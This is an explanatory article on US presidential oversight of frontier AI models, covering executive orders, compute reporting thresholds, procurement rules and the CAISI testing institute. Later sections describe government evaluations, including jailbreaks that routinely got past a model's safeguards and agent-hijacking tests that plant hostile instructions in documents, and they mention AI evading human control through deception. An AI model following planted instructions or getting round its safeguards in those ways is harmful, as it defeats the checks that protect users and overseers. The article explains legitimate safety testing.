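# White House Oversight of AI Models and Its Relation to Agency Testing and Standards

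## The offices involved and the powers a president can use

White House oversight of AI models consists of efforts by the US president and the president's staff offices to influence how companies test, release and sell advanced AI systems. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Private companies build these models, and Congress has passed no law requiring developers to seek federal approval before releasing one. Presidents have therefore relied on their authority over federal agencies, some older statutes written for other purposes, the government's purchasing power, and persuasion.

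In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used a Cold War defence statute to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he set up a voluntary process through which the government can examine certain models before release. Agencies do the testing, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity for the Defense Department. The White House sets the policy, but the agencies have the technical staff and most of the legal powers.

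### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though they have done so since George Washington. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress's research service, a draft usually goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which circulates it to the agencies it affects. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality before it goes to the president. President John F. Kennedy set up this process in 1962. Later presidents have sometimes skipped it, with no legal consequence.

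The president can direct officials in the executive branch, but private companies are outside that chain of command. To impose a duty on a company, a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and in domestic matters it nearly always comes from a statute. Richards gives the example of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other work. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Without a statute of that kind, a president can tell NIST to offer tests to all AI developers but cannot require any of them to take the tests.

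The leading case on this limit is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it and Congress had earlier rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

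Courts now rely less on the majority opinion in that case than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who measured a president's power by its relation to Congress. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorisation and the least when acting against its expressed or implied will. When Congress has been silent, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on events. A president who simply ordered AI developers to obtain a licence before each release would be in that zone at best, with no statute to cite and a private domestic industry opposing the order. Truman was in roughly the same position when he lost.

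A president hardly needs special legal authority to request cooperation. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause under which its section on model review does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. The administration presents the clause as part of its policy against burdensome regulation, but the clause also keeps the order well within the limits that *Youngstown* sets on presidential power.

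A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated. The June 2026 order, like most, ends with a standard paragraph that gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the government in court. A developer that hands over an unreleased model under the order can expect confidentiality protections, but if an agency broke them, the developer would have to sue under a contract or some other law. Companies can also sue when an agency carries out an order unlawfully, but they sue the agency because the main statute on judicial review of government action does not cover the president directly.

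Presidents also issue memoranda, which have the same legal force as executive orders if they rest on the same kind of authority. In June 2026, Trump used one to push national security agencies to partner more closely with AI companies and to have them protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

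### The offices and agencies

Four White House offices come up repeatedly: OMB, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council. None of them can legally order a private AI developer to do something. They exert influence by deciding what the agencies do, in what order and on what terms. Presidential orders often name a person instead of an office. The director of OSTP usually also holds the title "Assistant to the President for Science and Technology", and the "Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs" is the national security adviser, who runs the National Security Council's staff.

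| Body | Main job | What it can do to a private AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OMB | Oversees agency spending, purchasing and rulemaking | Set the terms on which agencies buy the developer's models |
| OSTP | Advises the president on science and technology | Nothing directly; its director shapes policy and advises on which models need review |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates federal cybersecurity policy | Nothing directly; the NSA consults this official on which models need review |
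| National Security Council | Coordinates defence, intelligence and foreign policy | Nothing directly; its staff can press an agency to use its powers |
| Commerce Department | Promotes and regulates trade | Require a licence before the developer exports a model |
| NIST (part of Commerce) | Develops measurements and standards | Test a model if the developer agrees |
| NSA | Gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks | Assess a model's hacking ability against a classified threshold |
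| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks | Order civilian agencies, but not the developer, to fix or remove software |
| Treasury | Manages federal finances and sanctions | Invite the developer into a joint effort to find and patch software flaws |
| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories and the nuclear weapons complex | Test a model for dangerous nuclear knowledge if the developer agrees |

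Presidential orders divide the work among agencies differently. In June 2026 Trump put Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the review process and gave NIST only a consulting role. The order does not mention the Energy Department, whose laboratories have the nuclear expertise needed to test models for weapons knowledge.

### Reports, agreements and export licences

The most forceful step a president can take is to compel a developer to report what it is building. This requires a statute that authorizes the government to demand information, and Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act. A company that ignores a valid demand breaks the law, but the reporting requirement gives the government no say over the release.

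Voluntary agreements need no statute and range from public pledges to signed testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit at NIST that tests AI models. Trump's administration prefers this approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that when companies signed a new accord on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A developer can decline an agreement or leave one without breaking any law, but it may hesitate because the government buys its products and controls its exports.

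Export licensing is compulsory. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, and can impose the requirement on one named company by letter. In June 2026 it used this power on two models from the developer Anthropic. Congress wrote these controls to govern exports, so they are an awkward way to limit what a company may release in the United States.

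### Buying models

The government can attach conditions to what it buys without any new law. The main example is Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, and wrote in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private marketplace but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

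Agencies may buy a large language model (LLM, the type of text-generating system behind chatbots) only if its developer followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosure, such as showing the agency the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question). If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays for taking the model out of service.

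Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to turn this into guidance. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) came out on December 11, three weeks late. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask every LLM vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system (known in the industry as a "card"), user guides, and a way for users to report biased output. For a more sensitive use, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can also request the results of the vendor's bias tests, which can involve asking the model matched pairs of political questions, or a list of changes the vendor made to comply with any government other than the federal one. As worded, the last item covers US states as well as foreign countries.

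Almost all of this evidence comes from the vendor. Hickok's (2026) main criticisms of the memo include this reliance on vendors and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only "to the extent practicable". The memo also exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply its principles there too, and it lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

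OMB's memo also excludes agencies' work on general-purpose standards and methods for testing AI, which is the kind of work NIST does. The memo therefore does not require an agency checking a chatbot for bias to use a NIST method, or require NIST to develop one based on the two principles.

Purchasing agencies have since turned the principles into contract language, with some changes. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, issued a standard AI clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that after industry criticism GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to ensure a model is accurate and objective. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for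 removal costs at 25% of the affected order, whereas Trump's executive order charged those costs to the vendor.

In other respects, the clause is stricter than anything in the OMB memo. The government may run its own automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause also overrides the contractor's conflicting terms of service. The government can therefore use an ordinary purchase to acquire testing rights and safety notices that no statute gives it over AI developers in general.

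The Pentagon followed on October 20 with templates for its own contracts. Its acquisition policy chief called compliance with the White House directives mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Individual commands and offices may still adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

A vendor that refuses a buyer's terms normally loses only the sale, but the Pentagon used a different law to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and exclude it after the company opposed the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the restrictions built into Anthropic's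 model Claude, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product does not pose the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting.

The matter is not settled. In August, a federal trial judge in a related case ruled against the government, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. That ruling remained in force after the September decision. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full appeals court would probably grant one. If the September ruling stands, a developer that limits what the military may do with its model could lose much more than one contract.

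### Reviewing agency rules

Congress has given some agencies the power to regulate private companies, and the White House influences the rules they write. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, agencies send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB. A rule can count as significant because it has a large economic effect, usually $100 million a year or more, conflicts with another agency's work, or raises new legal or policy issues. A binding rule on frontier models would almost certainly qualify.

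The agency submits the draft rule to OIRA with an assessment of the rule's costs and benefits. OIRA shows the draft to other agencies and White House offices, negotiates changes, and normally has 90 days to clear it or send it back with written reasons. Until then the agency may not publish it. After the public has commented on the proposal, the final version goes through OIRA again.

For three decades, independent regulatory agencies, typically commissions whose members the president cannot remove at will, were exempt from this review. Trump ended the exemption on February 18, 2025 by rewriting the definition of "agency" in Clinton's order. The change covers the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and others listed by the National Law Review. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy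 remained exempt, but its supervision of banks did not (Federal Register, 2025).

Trump added two controls that could matter as much as the review. OMB may adjust independent agencies' spending on particular activities, within the limits of the law. And no executive branch employee may officially interpret the law in a way that contradicts the president or the attorney general, unless one of them authorises it. If a commission concluded that an old consumer protection statute allowed it to set safety rules for AI models, it would now need OIRA's clearance for the rule and a legal interpretation that the attorney general did not reject.

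The White House can use OIRA review to delay, change or block a rule, but OIRA's approval does not give an agency powers that its statute lacks. The review covers rules, not individual actions, so an agency can investigate a company or decide on an export licence without it.

### Four questions

The effect of any of these powers in a given case depends on who decides (White House staff, an agency head, or the developer), what authority they act under and whether it would survive a court challenge, whose tests they use, and what happens if the company refuses. The choice of tests matters because a developer usually knows its model far better than any agency does.

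When a civilian agency buys an LLM under the July 2025 order, it decides whether the model meets the order's requirements, following procurement law and OMB's guidance. The agency relies mostly on documents from the vendor, which loses the sale if it refuses to provide them. In the June 2026 review process, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The law does not require developers to take part.

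## The 2023 order: compulsory reports and a new testing institute

President Biden made the first attempt at central oversight of AI models with *Executive Order 14110*, which he signed on October 30, 2023. Much of the order dealt with federal hiring, consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on their most powerful models, including models they were still training or only planning.

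### What developers had to report

Biden's order required reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a high level of skill at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability counted even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

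Commerce had 90 days to start requiring these companies to provide information on:

- current and planned training, including how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company secured them, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

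NIST was to write guidance for companies on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report, so the government stood to learn most from the companies that were already the most careful.

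Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that rented their computers to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The cloud rules rested on a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

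### Counting operations

A model's abilities are hard to judge before it is trained and tested, but a company can estimate in advance how much computing the training will take. The order therefore set reporting thresholds based on the number of computing operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used in training. These thresholds applied until Commerce defined its own technical conditions. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

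The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computing again, which brings the total to six operations. Commerce confirmed the counting convention behind this in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), under which a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

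Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is 38% of the general threshold, so the provisional test would not have required a report. Meta would have reached the threshold if it had trained the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. Commerce said in September 2024 that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so it would mainly have affected the next generation of models.

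A biology model could reach its threshold at a much smaller size. Training one with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion units of genetic sequence would have taken about 1.2 × 10^23 operations and required a report. The drafters presumably chose the lower threshold because biology models are much smaller than general chatbots but could still help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

The order required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre with fast connections between them. Running at full speed, such a cluster would need a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. Training runs never reach full speed, but at 40% of it the owner of a reportable cluster could still train a reportable model in about a month.

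Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less of it, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover. It also covers large models with no unusual harmful capabilities. To address this, the order required Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On September 11 it proposed a rule that would have replaced this survey with regular reporting.

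Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any it planned for the six months after the notification was due. The bureau would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

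The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It left biology models to a separate survey. It also proposed redefining a cluster by requiring faster connections between machines and dropping the requirement that they all be in one data centre. In its Federal Register notice, the bureau promised to keep the reported information confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars the government from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence.

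The proposal counted as a significant rule, so it was also subject to White House review by OIRA. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described Commerce's rule as unfinished, based on a copy from mid-November, two months before Biden left office.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

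The legal authority for the reporting duties came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure military supplies. Commerce relied on section 705 rather than the Act's power to put defence contracts first. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

Critics objected that Biden was using the Act, a law about defence supplies, to begin regulating the safety of a commercial industry, which was a job for Congress. The government was not trying to buy anything from AI developers, and the military faced no shortage of AI that the reports would relieve. Recent Supreme Court decisions helped their argument, since the justices had become unwilling to find sweeping new powers over the economy in old statutes without clear words from Congress.

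Commerce replied in the proposed rule. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether to encourage more development. It also needed test results and security details, because a defence manufacturer cannot safely use a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can manipulate. Adversaries might also use these models to develop weapons, so the government had to know about dangerous abilities to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

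The critics' argument would be much stronger against a licensing scheme than against a demand for information. Section 705 gives the president wide discretion over what to ask, and Commerce has long used it to survey other industries. A company that has to file reports is still free to release its model. The demand for results from the biological weapons tests was harder to justify, because they reveal little about whether defence manufacturers can get reliable AI. Quarterly reports with no end date look more like supervision of an industry than a study of one. No court ruled on the critics' argument before Trump revoked the order.

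### How the order divided the work

The White House kept the coordinating role. The order created a White House AI Council, chaired by the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, with 28 other named officials, including most of the cabinet, the directors of OMB and OSTP, and the National Cyber Director. The council was to ensure that agencies carried out the administration's AI policies on time and consistently. Commerce received the reports, and agencies with the relevant staff did the technical work.

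The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and red-team testing. These were to include a generative AI supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST also had to start developing benchmarks for harmful AI abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Although NIST is not a regulator, its red-team guidance would have shaped the results that companies had to report to Commerce from tests they ran themselves.

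The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure. Homeland Security was to report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations on regulating or overseeing the models involved. The order encouraged independent regulatory agencies to take part but did not require them to.

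Biden was prepared to make voluntary standards binding for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The order directed Homeland Security to work NIST's framework into safety guidelines for these operators. The national security adviser and the director of OMB would then coordinate steps to make all or suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. The order proposed no similar step for companies that train frontier models.

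### The AI Safety Institute

The order gave NIST testing duties but did not create a testing institute. Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST soon afterwards, and on August 29, 2024 the institute announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to access major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

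*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. They grew partly out of voluntary pledges that leading developers had made at the White House in July 2023. The Biden administration thus had both compulsory reporting and voluntary testing, but only the testing let government staff examine a model directly.

The first published result was for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British institutes tested in parallel before its release on October 22, 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the two had never before shared results from such tests. According to their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results for problems that might make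 the model look weaker than it was. They adjusted the instructions and software, ran the full tests, and checked the results again before writing them up.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The testers' software gave it a task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model proposed a command, the software ran it in an isolated environment and reported the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. For some tasks, the model got several attempts, and the task counted as solved if any of them succeeded.

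The two institutes used the same general approach for OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, NSA and CISA specialists helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. The results below come from that evaluation and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Each model's score is listed with the best score among the earlier models that the testers used for comparison.

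| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best earlier model | o1 | Best earlier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
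| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American cyber test, the gap between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge, 13 solved versus 14. The institutes calculated uncertainty by dividing the spread of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For a score of 13 out of 40, that gives a margin of about seven percentage points either way. The two cyber tests of o1 also gave opposite results: it beat the earlier models by 10 points on the American test and trailed them by 10 on the British one. The version of o1 the institutes received had trouble using tools, and they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors.

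In the biology tests, Claude's results depended heavily on the set-up. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading data tables. But when the American testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

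Both institutes also tested Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available methods, and the British testers did so routinely. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model. The institutes noted that other models had similar weaknesses and that developers can use further protections against misuse.

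Neither institute could have stopped the release, and they warned in their report against treating the results as a sign that the model was or was not safe to release. The tests covered a few subjects in a limited time and cost much less than paying people to do the same tasks. Users with more time and money would probably get more out of the model and find more ways around its safeguards.

### The October 2024 memorandum

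On October 24, 2024, Biden gave the institute a formal role in national security policy through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25. The text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* makes the institute the government's primary contact for private developers on voluntary safety testing, before and after release. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would be the one to tell the developer and pass on recommendations. Otherwise, companies would have had to deal with several agencies, each with its own tests and view of the risk.

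The institute's own tests were to be unclassified and to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. Biden told it to try to test at least two frontier models before release within 180 days, if companies cooperated. Classified work stayed with agencies that already handled secrets:

- The NSA was to build a capacity for rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.
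- The Energy Department, mainly through the agency that manages the nuclear weapons stockpile, was to lead on nuclear and radiological risks, with facilities for both classified and unclassified tests.
- Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to draw up a plan for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons.

Classified tests can use real knowledge of weapons and enemy methods, which a public question set cannot include. However, the testers may be unable to tell a developer exactly what its model did wrong. The memorandum tried to connect the two kinds of testing by requiring agencies to share their evaluation results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser, on what the tests had found and how good the testing methods were.

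The memorandum left the military and intelligence agencies, not the institute, to decide which models they could use. Any agency could run its own tests on a model it was thinking of buying.

Participation remained voluntary for developers, even in classified tests. The NSA and Energy Department had 120 days to develop their tests, and that period ended in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

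### What the revocation ended and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 presidential actions that the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled. The revocation ended the presidential instruction for Commerce to collect reports from AI developers, which the department's unfinished reporting rule was meant to carry out. It also ended the provisional compute thresholds and the White House AI Council.

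Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it, so a second order followed three days later. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required the president's science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Where the law allowed, agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Guidance and agreements that did not conflict could stay.

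The Defense Production Act and Commerce's general authority to survey industries under it were unaffected. Trump had ended one use of the statute without conceding that this use was unlawful. Part of the legal basis for the planned cloud rules also survived. Trump reported in a March 17 letter to Congress, published with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that the 2015 cyber emergency remained in effect.

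The AI Safety Institute outlasted the order because Commerce had set it up inside an existing agency and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

Biden's national security memorandum was not on the January list either, although Trump ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda. The memorandum stayed in effect for more than 16 months after Biden's executive order ended, until Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, with the one that pushed security agencies to work more closely with AI companies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

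## CAISI: model testing and standards inside the Commerce Department

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But CAISI stayed inside NIST and continued much of the institute's work, signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing their models and writing guidelines.

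Lutnick asked CAISI to lead the government's unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, and to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also named models acting autonomously, but Lutnick's examples left this out. He put more weight on foreign models, asking CAISI to compare them with American ones, track their adoption, and look for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone could trigger later. He also asked it to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That is an awkward job for a testing unit, because foreign regulators may doubt that its results on American models are neutral.

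In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policy instructions to agencies. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the plan gave CAISI 17 tasks in measurement, voluntary standards, security research, national security evaluations, coordination between agencies and analysis of foreign competition. One was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Another was to work with American developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks. The plan provided no funding and placed no duties on companies.

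On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

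### Money, leadership and legal basis

CAISI has offices in Washington and San Francisco and reports directly to NIST's director. Its six teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None of them was hiring at the end of September 2026. Its funding for 2026 is about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British government's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

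CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI. In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI still had no permanent leader. Khanna (2026) also cited reports that the White House had pushed Fall out.

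The White House has since moved to take more direct control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information on October 12 that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

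Presidents and commerce secretaries can easily reorganize CAISI because Congress has not written its duties into law. It works under NIST's general authority to research measurement and support standards, and under voluntary agreements with companies. A future secretary could presumably close it by announcement, which is how Lutnick renamed it. Transformer pointed out in July that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal obligation to listen to CAISI's experts.

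### The May 2026 agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with three leading American developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with two others, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those dated from 2024, and CAISI had renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

The agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do joint research with the developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New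 U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

NIST did not mention any power to delay a release, demand access to a model or order a developer to fix a flaw. It said any product improvements based on the tests would be voluntary. The administration has not disclosed the agreements' terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a developer must give or what CAISI may publish. Later in May, Commerce removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

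CAISI's results do not bind any company, but they can matter if an agency with legal or purchasing power acts on them. For example, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to help evaluate models when the government buys them for USAi, its platform for federal staff. A poor result could reduce a developer's sales to the government.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The effect of these tests is hard to judge. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute's larger staff might explain the difference, or CAISI might have given its findings to the companies in confidence.

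### How an evaluation runs

To test a model, CAISI needs a copy of it or a connection to it. An American developer can agree to give CAISI private access before release. Chinese developers have no such agreements, so CAISI has mostly tested their open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran the model on rented cloud machines with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It then repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and matched the published score, which suggested that its setup had not weakened the model.

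Tests of dangerous abilities usually work better with the safeguards off. With safeguards on, a model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same score as one that cannot write it, even though an attacker who got around the refusals could use the first model. To test the safeguards, evaluators need the version that the public will use. They try to jailbreak it, or test for agent hijacking by planting hostile instructions in a document or web page to see whether an agent follows them.

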